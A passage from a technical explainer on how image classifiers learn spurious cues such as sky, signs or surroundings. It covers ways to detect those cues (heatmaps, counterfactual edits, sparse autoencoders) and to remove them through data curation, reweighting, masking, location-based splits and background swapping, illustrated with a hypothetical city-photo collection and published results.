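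Summarising many heatmaps is safer than picking a few examples. The ratio *R* in the Delft experiment summarised them by object type. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also divides each picture into segments and combines these with the heatmaps. In tests that included a synthetic dataset derived from ImageNet, the method detected shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the pictures and hardly affected accuracy.

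### Changing one cue at a time

A counterfactual edit tests directly whether a cue affects the answer. The builder can replace a clear sky with a cloudy one, blank the signs or remove the building, and then run the model again. ImageNet-W did this by adding a watermark. Adebayo and colleagues use a simple measure that they call the spurious score. For city A and cloud, it is

score = (pictures whose answer changes to A when cloud is added) / (clear pictures that the model did not label A)

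A network counted as relying on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as free of all three planted cues if every score was below 0.1.

Recording probabilities as well as answers helps distinguish models that get the same score. The cloud rule gives a clear-sky photograph a 10% probability of showing city A, and adding clouds raises this to 90%. If the photograph has a façade typical of city B, the ideal classifier that combines sky and façade gives city A a probability of only 2%, which rises to 61% with clouds. Both models change their answer, so both score 1 on such photographs, but the second model's probabilities are lower because it also takes the façade into account.

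Removing the building tests whether the surroundings are enough to identify the city. A classifier with two cities to choose from has to name one even if it sees only a car park, so it will be right half the time by chance. If it names the right city far more often than that, the surroundings contain useful cues and the model can use them. It might still rely on the building when one is present.

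Any edit can change more than the intended cue. A pasted sky can leave a bright fringe around the trees, and a cloudy one won't match sharp shadows on a façade. Software that fills the gap left by a removed building may add a new building.

A sham edit, like the patch on a bare wall in the test with blanked signs, helps measure how much the network responds to editing flaws. Suppose that replacing clear skies with cloudy ones changes the answer for 40% of photographs, while replacing them with other clear skies, using the same software, changes it for 5%. Cloud then accounts for about 35 percentage points. This control does not cover the mismatch between the added clouds and the sharp shadows in the original photographs, so the builder should also replace cloudy skies with clear ones and check that the answers change in the opposite direction.

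Networks can also learn to recognise the edits themselves. An earlier team had pasted single damaged buildings into intact scenes to create more examples of isolated damage. When Guo and colleagues trained a model with such composites, it detected 88% of the pasted buildings in new composites. On real buildings in the two isolated groups, its average accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.9% before. The model had apparently learned what the composites look like. If a model has been trained on edited pictures, its success on similar ones is therefore poor evidence that it no longer uses a shortcut.

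### Moving a building to another neighbourhood

To find out why the damage models failed on isolated buildings, Guo and colleagues moved buildings into new surroundings without changing their pixels. They chose 500 damaged buildings from damaged neighbourhoods and 500 intact ones from intact neighbourhoods. They pasted each building, with a four-pixel rim, onto an empty site elsewhere, in both the pre-disaster and post-disaster pictures. At least four buildings stood near the new site, either all intact or all badly damaged. In a third test, they removed the building and left only the damaged surroundings. The table gives the results for disasters other than floods.

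| Test | Seven existing models | Model that sees only the building |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged building among intact ones: labelled damaged | 11–23% | 90–91% |
| Intact building among damaged ones: labelled damaged | 73–87% | 4–5% |
| Empty site among damaged buildings: labelled damaged | 56–89% | not reported |

The building-only model's results show that the buildings alone contained enough evidence for the right answer, but the other models mostly relied on the neighbouring buildings. Flaws from the pasting are unlikely to explain this. If the models had mistaken the edge of the pasted patch for damage, they would have labelled buildings moved in either direction as damaged, but they labelled most of the damaged ones as intact. The building-only model does not help rule out such flaws, because it received almost the same pixels before and after the move. Moving an intact building to another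 intact neighbourhood would be a useful sham edit.

The paper's conclusion extends this finding to models that receive the building's outline as an extra input. But the published results of the move cover only seven of the nine models and omit the two that use the outline. Those two did poorly on real isolated buildings, which makes it plausible that they rely on neighbouring buildings but does not establish it.

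The researchers then combined each existing model with two others, one given only the building and one trained on pictures in which the surroundings were often swapped for those of another building. Multiplying the three models' probabilities reduced the share of moved intact buildings labelled as damaged from 73–87% to 27–44%. Errors on real buildings fell much less, by 8% to 18% in the isolated groups. In İslahiye, the combined models still missed 58% to 68% of the destroyed buildings. Reliance on the neighbours was therefore only part of the problem there, even though it was very strong in the move test.

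### Searching for unknown cues

All these edits require the builder to suspect a particular cue. To find new cues to test, the builder can collect the photographs that the model gets wrong, group similar ones and look through each group. If most of the misclassified photographs of city A have clear skies, the sky is worth testing. This method fails if the test set contains no exceptions, for example if every photograph of city A is cloudy.

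Researchers can cluster heatmaps too, even for pictures that the model gets right. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who reported the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, grouped similar heatmaps and showed the groups to a person, according to Steinmann and colleagues. A tag in the same corner of many pictures should produce a distinct group, but signs at different heights along a street may not.

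The survey also describes methods that train a small, deliberately weak network to pick up the easiest cues, on the assumption that these are often spurious. In the collection of a thousand photographs, such a network might learn only the sky and get the 100 exceptions wrong. The model's builder could then look at what those pictures have in common. But if the façades were easier to learn than the sky, the method would flag the façades as the likely shortcut.

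Other methods remove bands of fine or coarse detail one at a time to see which ones the network depends on. Steinmann and colleagues point out that most detection methods still need human judgement and that researchers rarely state the methods' assumptions.

#### Finding where a suspected cue lies

Sometimes the builder suspects that a model relies on a particular attribute but does not know which part of the picture reveals it. If the photographs of city A come from one camera and those of city B from another, traces of the camera could be in the corners or the sky. Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR for this problem. It compares three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute.

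For each test picture, OSCAR divides a heatmap into regions and ranks them by importance. It then takes the median rank of each region over all pictures, which gives one ranking *r* per model. The balanced model serves as a baseline. A linear regression removes whatever its ranking can explain from the other two:

*e*(test) = *r*(test) − *a* − *b* · *r*(balanced)

*e*(attribute) = *r*(attribute) − *c* − *d* · *r*(balanced)

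The result is the correlation between the two remainders. A high value means that the tested model and the model that predicts the attribute differ from the balanced model in the same regions and in the same direction. Multiplying the two standardised remainders for a region gives its share of the correlation. A region can score high either because both models use it more than the balanced one does or because both use it less, so the builder needs to check the rankings as well as the map.

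For the networks trained on the unbalanced celebrity pictures, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97. It fell as the researchers added exceptions to the training data. They then reduced the influence of the suspect regions inside a trained ResNet-50 and increased the influence of the regions used by the balanced model. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they made the same adjustments in the wrong places, accuracy averaged 21.1%, which is good evidence that the location mattered. With a second network, accuracy rose less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. On chest X-rays, one network improved by about four points and the other became slightly worse.

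OSCAR relies on the same region showing roughly the same thing in every picture. This holds for cropped faces and may hold approximately for pictures from a survey car, with road at the bottom and sky at the top, but not for a mixture of phone pictures. The method also requires labels for the suspected attribute and enough exceptions to train the balanced model. In the collection of a thousand photographs, the smallest groups have 50 pictures each, so a fully balanced training set would contain only 200.

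#### Muting the units that follow a cue

A cue may also correspond to certain units inside the network, but a single unit often responds to several things, such as cloud and pale stone. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to separate them. It converts the features from the layer before the final scores into a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and reconstructs the original features from that list. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for large numbers in the list, so that ideally each number responds to one thing.

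Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They labelled some pictures by whether a known cue was present, and calculated the correlation between the cue and each unit of the autoencoder. They then zeroed the 1% of units with the highest correlations, reconstructed the features and passed them to the original final layer, so the classifier needed no retraining.

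One test used skin pictures in which coloured bandages appeared with half of the benign growths and 0.5% of the malignant ones. With 25 labelled pictures per group, muting raised ResNet-50's accuracy on malignant growths with bandages from 33.5% to 74.9%. On Waterbirds, its accuracy in the worst group rose from 67.9% to 83.3%. The method worked less well for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, whose accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group rose from 20.2% to 41.2%. Retraining its final layer instead, with the same number of labelled pictures, gave 58.4%.

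If muting a few units greatly improves accuracy on the exceptions, the network was probably relying on the cue. A builder should still compare the result with muting the same number of random units, and with passing the features through the autoencoder without muting any units, because the reconstruction alone can change the predictions. On Waterbirds, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed about level until more than 70% of the units were muted. Ahsan and colleagues interpret this as a stable separation between the cue and the birds, but it could also mean that many units had little effect on the predictions.

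These experiments all start from a known cue. To search for an unknown one, a developer could look at the photographs that activate each unit in the model most strongly and try to identify what they share. If a unit responds mainly to vertical signboards, for example, the developer can mask the signboards in new photographs and check whether the predicted city changes.

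## How curation removes the link between cue and label

If tests show that a city classifier relies on the sky, its builder can change the training photographs so that the sky no longer predicts the city. In the collection of a thousand photographs, city A has 450 cloudy and 50 clear pictures, and city B has 50 cloudy and 450 clear ones. The builder can remove the link by discarding photographs, weighting them or taking new ones until cloud is equally common in both cities.

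*Subsampling* discards photographs at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. Here it keeps 50 per group, or 200 of the 1,000 photographs.

*Weighting* keeps every photograph but changes how much each one counts in the loss:

weight = all photographs / (number of groups × photographs in this group)

A common photograph gets a weight of 1,000 / (4 × 450), or about 0.56, and a rare one gets 1,000 / (4 × 50) = 5. Each group then has a total weight of 250.

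*Collecting* adds 400 new clear photographs of city A and 400 new cloudy photographs of city B, the two rare groups, so that all four groups have 450.

| Remedy | Photographs | Correct under the rule "cloudy means A, clear means B" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |
| Subsampling | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Weighting | 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 by weight (50%) |
| Collecting | 1,800 | 900 (50%) |

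Balancing the collection raises the loss of a model that relies on the sky. A model that gives city A a probability of 0.9 under cloud and 0.1 under a clear sky had an average loss of 0.33 on the original collection. Its loss on any of the balanced versions is 1.20, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that always gives each city a probability of 0.5, so training now weakens the response to the sky. The façade cue is still right 85% of the time, while the sky no longer helps to identify the city. For a cloudy photograph whose façade indicates city B, the best estimate of the probability of city A therefore falls from 61% to 15%.

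### What each remedy costs

Subsampling throws away four-fifths of this collection, and the discarded pictures may show kinds of building that the remaining 200 do not. Even so, subsampling can give higher accuracy in the worst group than training on every picture. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, has 4,795 training pictures but only 56 in its smallest group, so subsampling leaves 224. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), a network trained on the subsample reached 89.1% in its worst group, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training and 87.6% for weighting. On a task with celebrity faces, the figures were 85.6%, 79.7% and 84.3%. The networks had already learned general features from ImageNet, which probably explains why so few pictures were enough.

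The differences between subsampling and weighting are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Subsampling was much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 33 for weighting, and it needed less careful tuning. With only weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy over two image and two text datasets fell by an average of 12 points with weighting and 1.5 with subsampling.

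Memorisation helps explain this. Once a large network has memorised the 100 rare photographs, their loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by five changes almost nothing. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that enlarging networks already big enough to fit every training example raised worst-group error with weighting but lowered it with subsampling. On celebrity faces, a large subsampled network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small weighted one.

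Weighting also uses less of the data than it seems to. A thousand photographs with these weights estimate an average only about as precisely as 360 equally weighted ones (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). Many programs apply the weights by drawing rare photographs more often. In a first pass of 1,000 draws, the network trains on each rare photograph about five times but on only 43% of the common ones. Stopping early therefore makes weighting resemble subsampling, as Idrissi and colleagues point out.

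Collecting new photographs keeps all the existing ones and adds information about more buildings, but it takes the most work. If only one day in ten is clear in city A, a team that takes 20 photographs a day has to wait about 200 days for the 20 clear days it needs.

New photographs can also introduce a new cue. Suppose the team takes the 800 extra pictures with a new camera. Each city then has 500 pictures from the old camera and 400 from the new one, so the city can't be predicted from the camera or the weather alone, but it can be predicted from both together. Cloudy pictures from the old camera usually show city A, while those from the new camera always show city B. A network that learned this combination would correctly label 1,700 of the 1,800 photographs, or 94%. The combination is harder to learn than a single cue. The team can rule it out by also using the new camera to photograph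 city A under cloud and city B under clear skies.

All three remedies require someone to record the weather in each photograph. If there is time to label only some of them, the first should be the validation photographs, which developers use to choose between trained models. Idrissi and colleagues chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, the chosen models' worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

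### One procedure for every city

Balancing works only for cues that the builder has thought of. Photographing both cities in the same way also removes the link for cues that nobody records. The team can use one camera, visit both cities in the same months, and photograph façades from the same distance and at the same camera tilt. Traces of the lens or file format may remain, but they no longer distinguish the cities.

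The team can keep the weather constant or vary it equally across both cities. If the team photographs both cities only under cloud, the network cannot use the sky to tell them apart, but it may later fail on sunlit façades with hard shadows. Photographing each city on ten cloudy and ten clear days takes longer, but it trains the network on both kinds of light.

Street views from one provider may be taken with different equipment. *OpenStreetView-5M* (2024), which presents about five million street photographs for geolocation, notes that a small fleet of vehicles with a few cameras usually covers a region. Players of the game GeoGuessr recognise Google's pictures of Ghana by a piece of duct tape on the car's roof rack. A curator can look for such marks by comparing the bottom edge of many pictures from the same city.

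When pictures come from archives, using several sources for each city helps only if every source supplies the cities in the same proportions. If one archive has 400 pictures of city A and 100 of city B, the curator can keep 100 of each. Another archive that covers both cities can be kept out of training and used to test the model on a new source.

### Cropping to the façade

Cropping removes an object's surroundings, so the curator doesn't have to identify every cue in them. *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024), a collection of German street pictures labelled by road surface, recommends keeping only the lower half of each picture and the middle half of its width, because the labelled road lies at the bottom centre. This crop keeps a quarter of the picture and removes most of the sky. For architecture, the curator would instead draw a rectangle inside each façade, below the roofline and above the parked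 cars.

A crop can still reveal how someone took the picture. If the buildings of city A appear small because the photographer stood across a square, a program has to enlarge those crops more, and networks can detect enlargement. The curator can require every crop to be at least 224 pixels on each side in the original, so that the program only shrinks them, and check that the amount of shrinking is similar in both cities. Cropping out the sky reduces the weather cue but does not remove it, because a façade photographed under cloud still has soft shadows.

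Cropping photographs below the roofline also prevents a network from learning to use gables and mansard roofs, which may be among the best evidence of a city's architecture.

### When the mask becomes the cue

Masking paints over only the sky or the signs, usually in one flat colour. The outline of the painted area can then predict the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) illustrates this with a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Painting over the object hides its pixels, but the position of the mask still shows which side it was on. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives obelisks and sunglasses as examples of objects that remain recognisable from the shape of the mask.

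In the hypothetical collection of 2,000 photographs each of Tokyo and Paris, Japanese writing appears in 70% of the Tokyo pictures and 1% of the Paris ones. If the curator paints a grey patch over Japanese writing and nothing else, the patch appears in exactly the same pictures. Labelling every picture with a patch as Tokyo and the rest as Paris is then right for 84.5% of the collection, the same as when the writing was visible.

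Masking all writing helps, but Tokyo's tall vertical signs would still leave tall vertical patches. Decoys are a more complete solution. The curator can copy the outlines of Tokyo's patches onto 1,380 of the Paris photographs without Japanese writing, which brings the share with a patch to 70% in both cities. Paris patches of other shapes need matching decoys in Tokyo. When the sky is masked, the mask's outline is the skyline, which counts as architecture if the rooftops do. But the mask's size also depends on the camera's tilt, so the tilt has to match between cities.

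Anyone who masks the training photographs also has to mask every photograph that the finished classifier receives. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example of convolutional networks misclassifying a picture after researchers masked any small part of it. The networks seemed to base their answers on the pattern of the mask. Adding random decoys during training would make such errors less likely, because the network would have seen patches in many positions.

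### Duplicates and neighbours

Web collections often contain the same photograph several times, in different sizes or with different compression, which distorts the balance between groups. If 20 of the 50 clear photographs of city A are copies of one picture, the group has only 31 distinct photographs, and a weight of 5 for each file gives that picture a total weight of 100. The curator should therefore remove duplicates before counting the groups.

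Copies of a photograph in both the training and test sets also inflate the test score, as do different photographs of the same building. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), a study of geolocation, measures the distance from each test location to the nearest training location. On two common test sets of Flickr photographs, 87% to 97% of the test locations had a training location within one kilometre, and in one of these sets the median distance was 81 metres. On OpenStreetView-5M, whose builders deliberately separated the training and test locations, the share was 0.1% and the median distance was 4.3 kilometres.

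*EO-Gym* (2026) also checks satellite images for source identifiers that occur in both training and test data, and for coordinates that are identical after rounding. It found 35 shared identifiers in one subset. Both checks would also work for street pictures.

To prevent such overlap, the builder first divides each city by location. *You Are Here* (2019), which matches Street View pictures with maps, holds out three areas of Manhattan with 5,000 locations each and trains on the rest of Manhattan and on Pittsburgh. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) proposes splits for driving data in which no test sample lies within five metres of a training sample. It also distinguishes tests in new parts of the training cities from tests in other cities. A classifier of building styles could be tested in a new city, but a classifier that names cities can only be tested in new parts of its training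 cities, because it has no labels for others.

A gap of five metres between training and test photographs is too small for façades, since a picture taken along a street can show buildings a hundred metres away. The dataset builder can instead lay a grid over the city, assign whole squares to training or testing, and remove test photographs taken near the edge of a square. A 50-metre margin removes up to 36% of the test area with 500-metre squares and up to 19% with one-kilometre squares. Towers visible from several squares need a check by hand.

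A location split still takes the training and test photographs from the same source. If a team photographed all of city A on one cloudy day, the training and test squares share that sky. *OpenStreetView-5M* acknowledges that the same vehicle may appear in both its training and test sets on different days. If the collection is large enough, the builder should also keep all photographs from the same day or the same photographer on one side of the split.

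### City-GAN's thousand façades

For *City-GAN*, Bachl and Ferreira (2019) curated a collection of city façades. They listed valid addresses in Vienna, Paris, Amsterdam and Manhattan, sampled them at random and downloaded the Google Street View pictures, all with the camera tilted 20 degrees upwards. They kept a picture only if façades formed an unbroken path from its left edge to its right edge and it showed nothing unusual, such as a construction site. The final collection had 1,000 pictures per city.

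These rules hold the provider and the tilt constant and exclude parks, car parks and most wide views, but they don't control for weather, season or signs. They also narrow the concept, because a street of detached houses fails the rule about gaps. The collection therefore shows Vienna as a city of continuous street fronts, and a model trained on it would learn little that helps it recognise the suburbs.

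The researchers used the pictures to train a generative adversarial network. One part of the network turns random numbers into pictures, the other learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. Both parts also received the name of the city, so the network produces new façades for a given city and does not classify photographs.

For comparison, Bachl and Ferreira trained the system on 500,000 pictures each of Amsterdam, Washington, Florence, Las Vegas and Manhattan from an existing dataset. The only restriction was a camera angle between 0 and 40 degrees. They judged the generated pictures to be about as good as those from the curated set, although the system had trained on 500 times as many photographs per city. It produced whole streets, with buildings on both sides, instead of façades alone.

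When the researchers changed the city, the generated pictures also changed in ways unrelated to façades. Moving from Amsterdam to Washington added many trees, because most of the Washington photographs showed trees. Buildings in Washington and Las Vegas stood farther from the camera. Other changes were architectural, such as taller buildings with more and smaller windows in Manhattan, and colours shifted from Amsterdam's red towards Florence's beige. The system learned all of these features in the same way, through their association with the label.

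This is good evidence that trees and camera distance correlate with the city label in an uncurated street collection, and a classifier trained on the same photographs could use both. It is weaker evidence for the effect of curation, because only Amsterdam and Manhattan appear in both collections, and the trees and the distance were most obvious in two cities that the curated set did not include. The researchers also judged the pictures by eye and did not count trees in either set. Training the same system on curated and uncurated pictures of the same cities would show whether curation removes the link.

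### Changing the training instead of the photographs

Group-robust training changes the loss instead of the collection. The best-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises Σ *q*·*L*, where *L* is a group's average loss and *q* is a weight that grows as long as that loss is high. In the thousand photographs, a model that follows the sky has a loss of about 0.1 in the common groups and 2.3 in the rare ones, so the weight shifts to the rare groups until the model does better on them. Unlike fixed weighting, Group DRO adapts to groups that are hard for other reasons, but it has the same weakness, since a network can lower the loss by memorising the rare photographs. It therefore needs strong weight decay or early stopping. It also needs group labels for every training and validation photograph. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy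 was 86.9% on celebrity faces and 87.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.6% and 89.1% for subsampling, which took about an eighth of the time per pass. For pictures with one dominant cue, plain curation does about as well. Group DRO had a clear advantage only on a text dataset where the spurious cue was present in a small share of the examples.

Last-layer retraining starts from a network already trained on the unbalanced photographs. The developer keeps all its features but replaces the final layer with a new one, trained on held-out photographs with equal numbers from every group. This takes little compute, and it works if the network has learned about façades but gives them too little weight. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method had seemed to help even when the held-out photographs were unbalanced.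 They found that the gain came mainly from the held-out set being better balanced than the training set, and that the method brought no improvement when the two sets had the same proportions. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the gain came from a difference between the features of seen and unseen photographs. Last-layer retraining is therefore largely curation applied to a small collection. In the running example, holding back 200 photographs gives only ten in each rare group, so the balanced set has 40 photographs.

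Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested both methods under conditions close to this. Most of their collections had 1,000 pictures, with a spurious cue that matched the label 98% of the time in one or both classes. A rare group then had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Accuracy on two pictures can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is almost useless for choosing between models. Delzer and Bender conclude that scarce validation pictures and missing group labels are serious obstacles to using such methods in practice.

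The most consistent method in the comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits photographs instead of reweighting them. A program alters a picture slightly until the classifier's answer changes. A person or a more reliable model then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If the edit only turned a clear sky cloudy, the label stays the same, and the edited picture is added to the training set as an example of a rare group. This works even if a rare group has no pictures at the start, when the other methods mostly cannot be used.

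### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Empty groups are also the main reason for a method that Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, proposed in June. It has three steps:

1. A small network divides each picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and predicts which patches belong to the subject.
2. A second network fills the hole that the subject leaves, which gives a complete background.
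3. During training, a program pastes each subject onto a random background, after turning, moving or resizing it slightly.

For Waterbirds, one person labelled the patches in 287 pictures by hand in a little over four hours. The first step uses a strict mask to cut out the bird with little of the old background, and a generous mask to remove every part of the bird from the background.

Nobody has to label the backgrounds, because the program chooses a class at random and takes a background from an image in that class. In the running example, half the skies would come from city A, where 90% are cloudy, and half from city B, where 10% are, so every façade would have a 50% chance of getting a cloudy sky.

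Roder and Schweighofer trained networks on Waterbirds once with all groups and once without any birds on the "wrong" background. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | With rare groups | Without rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

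When there were no photographs in which the cue and the label disagreed, Group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training. Both methods depend on such photographs.

Accuracy depended more on the masks than on the method of filling. In a separate test, the researchers derived the patch labels from the exact bird outlines that come with Waterbirds. Accuracy fell sharply when they marked only patches completely covered by the bird, but fell little when they marked every patch that contained any part of it. Replacing the filling network with the average colour of the picture lowered accuracy by only a few points.

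The benchmarks favour this method, however. Waterbirds is made of pictures with pasted birds, so its test pictures resemble the swapped training pictures. The other two benchmarks, of dogs and vehicles, are also synthetic. Roder and Schweighofer report that worst-group accuracy on the vehicles rose from 9.5% to 87.2%, but on the easiest of six tests with dogs the method did no better than ordinary training. These results do not show how the method performs on real photographs. In Guo and colleagues' study of disaster damage, training on pasted buildings helped on new composites but not on real isolated buildings.

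City photographs would also be harder because a façade, unlike a bird, meets the pavement, the neighbouring buildings and the sky. A façade in full sun looks wrong under a pasted grey sky, and the network could still predict the city from the sunlight on the wall. Signs on the façade would move with it. Roder and Schweighofer state that their method does not deal with spurious cues in the subject itself and can produce implausible scenes.

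One practical advantage of swapping over masking is that the finished classifier takes ordinary photographs, so nobody has to separate the building from its surroundings in each new image.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

The examples so far each have one spurious cue, but real streets have several. Li and colleagues, who found the carton watermark in ImageNet, built a dataset called UrbanCars to test networks on images with more than one. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and an object to the right of the car. The network has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, urban cars appear with an urban background, such as an alley, and an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, each 95% of the time. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows,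 at the same rates. The two cues vary independently, so both are mismatched with the car in only 0.25% of the pictures.

The table shows accuracy on pictures that combine cues and cars in the same proportions as the training set, and how many percentage points it changes when one or both cues do not match the car.

| Method | Usual mixture | Background disagrees | Object disagrees | Both disagree |
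|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the backgrounds removed the reliance on the background but more than tripled the drop in accuracy for unusual objects. Balancing the objects reduced reliance on the objects but increased reliance on the background. Group DRO and last-layer retraining also shifted reliance to the other cue when they had labels for only one, though the increase was small for last-layer retraining.

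The likely reason is that balancing the backgrounds leaves the object as the only easy cue, and the object still matches the car 95% of the time. Subsampling by background also keeps only 10% of the pictures, including only a tenth of those in which the object doesn't match the car, and a network can memorise those few more easily. Balancing both cues avoids the problem but keeps only 1% of the pictures, which probably explains the low accuracy of 71.1%.

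Balancing only one cue can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which pictures the classifier receives. When neither cue matched the label, balancing the backgrounds raised accuracy from 28% to 57%. When only the object failed to match, accuracy fell from 86% to 56%. In a city collection, a curator who balances the weather but ignores the signs could end up with a network that is reliable in any weather but worse than before on photographs of a Japanese restaurant in Paris.

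Methods that try to find the exceptions without labels had similar trouble. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, treats its mistakes as the exceptions and gives them more weight in a second training. When the first training on UrbanCars lasted one pass, the network's answers agreed with the background 83% of the time, so its mistakes were mostly on images with unusual backgrounds. After the second training, the network relied less on the background and more on the object. When the first training lasted two passes, the network used the object more, and after the second training it relied less on the object and more on the background.

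Random changes to the pictures can also do harm. CutMix, a common technique that pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, increased the accuracy drop on unusual backgrounds from 15 to 45 points. Roder and Schweighofer also found that a combination of CutMix, blended pictures and colour changes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Without the rare groups, it fell from 33.4% to 15.9%.

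Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble. The builder lists the suspected cues and makes one kind of edited picture for each. For a city classifier, the edits could be swapping skies and blanking signs. All pictures pass through the same feature layers, but each kind of edit has its own final layer, as do the unedited pictures. Another layer estimates how closely a new picture resembles each kind, and the model weights the final layers' answers accordingly. The researchers keep the final layers separate because an edit against one cue can make another more prominent.

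The method did well on UrbanCars, and on ImageNet it reduced reliance on the watermark, texture and background together. It needs a list of cues but no labels for individual pictures. On UrbanCars, the researchers edited the same two cues they had planted, but a city collection comes with no such list. An unlisted cue, such as the camera, would still predict the label as well as before.

Balancing more cues soon becomes impossible in a small collection. Two cities and four cues with two values each (weather, season, camera and writing on signs) make 32 groups, so a thousand photographs give an average of 31 per group, and rare combinations may have none. The builder of a small collection gains most from fixing the camera and season when taking the photographs, which leaves only the weather and the writing to balance afterwards.
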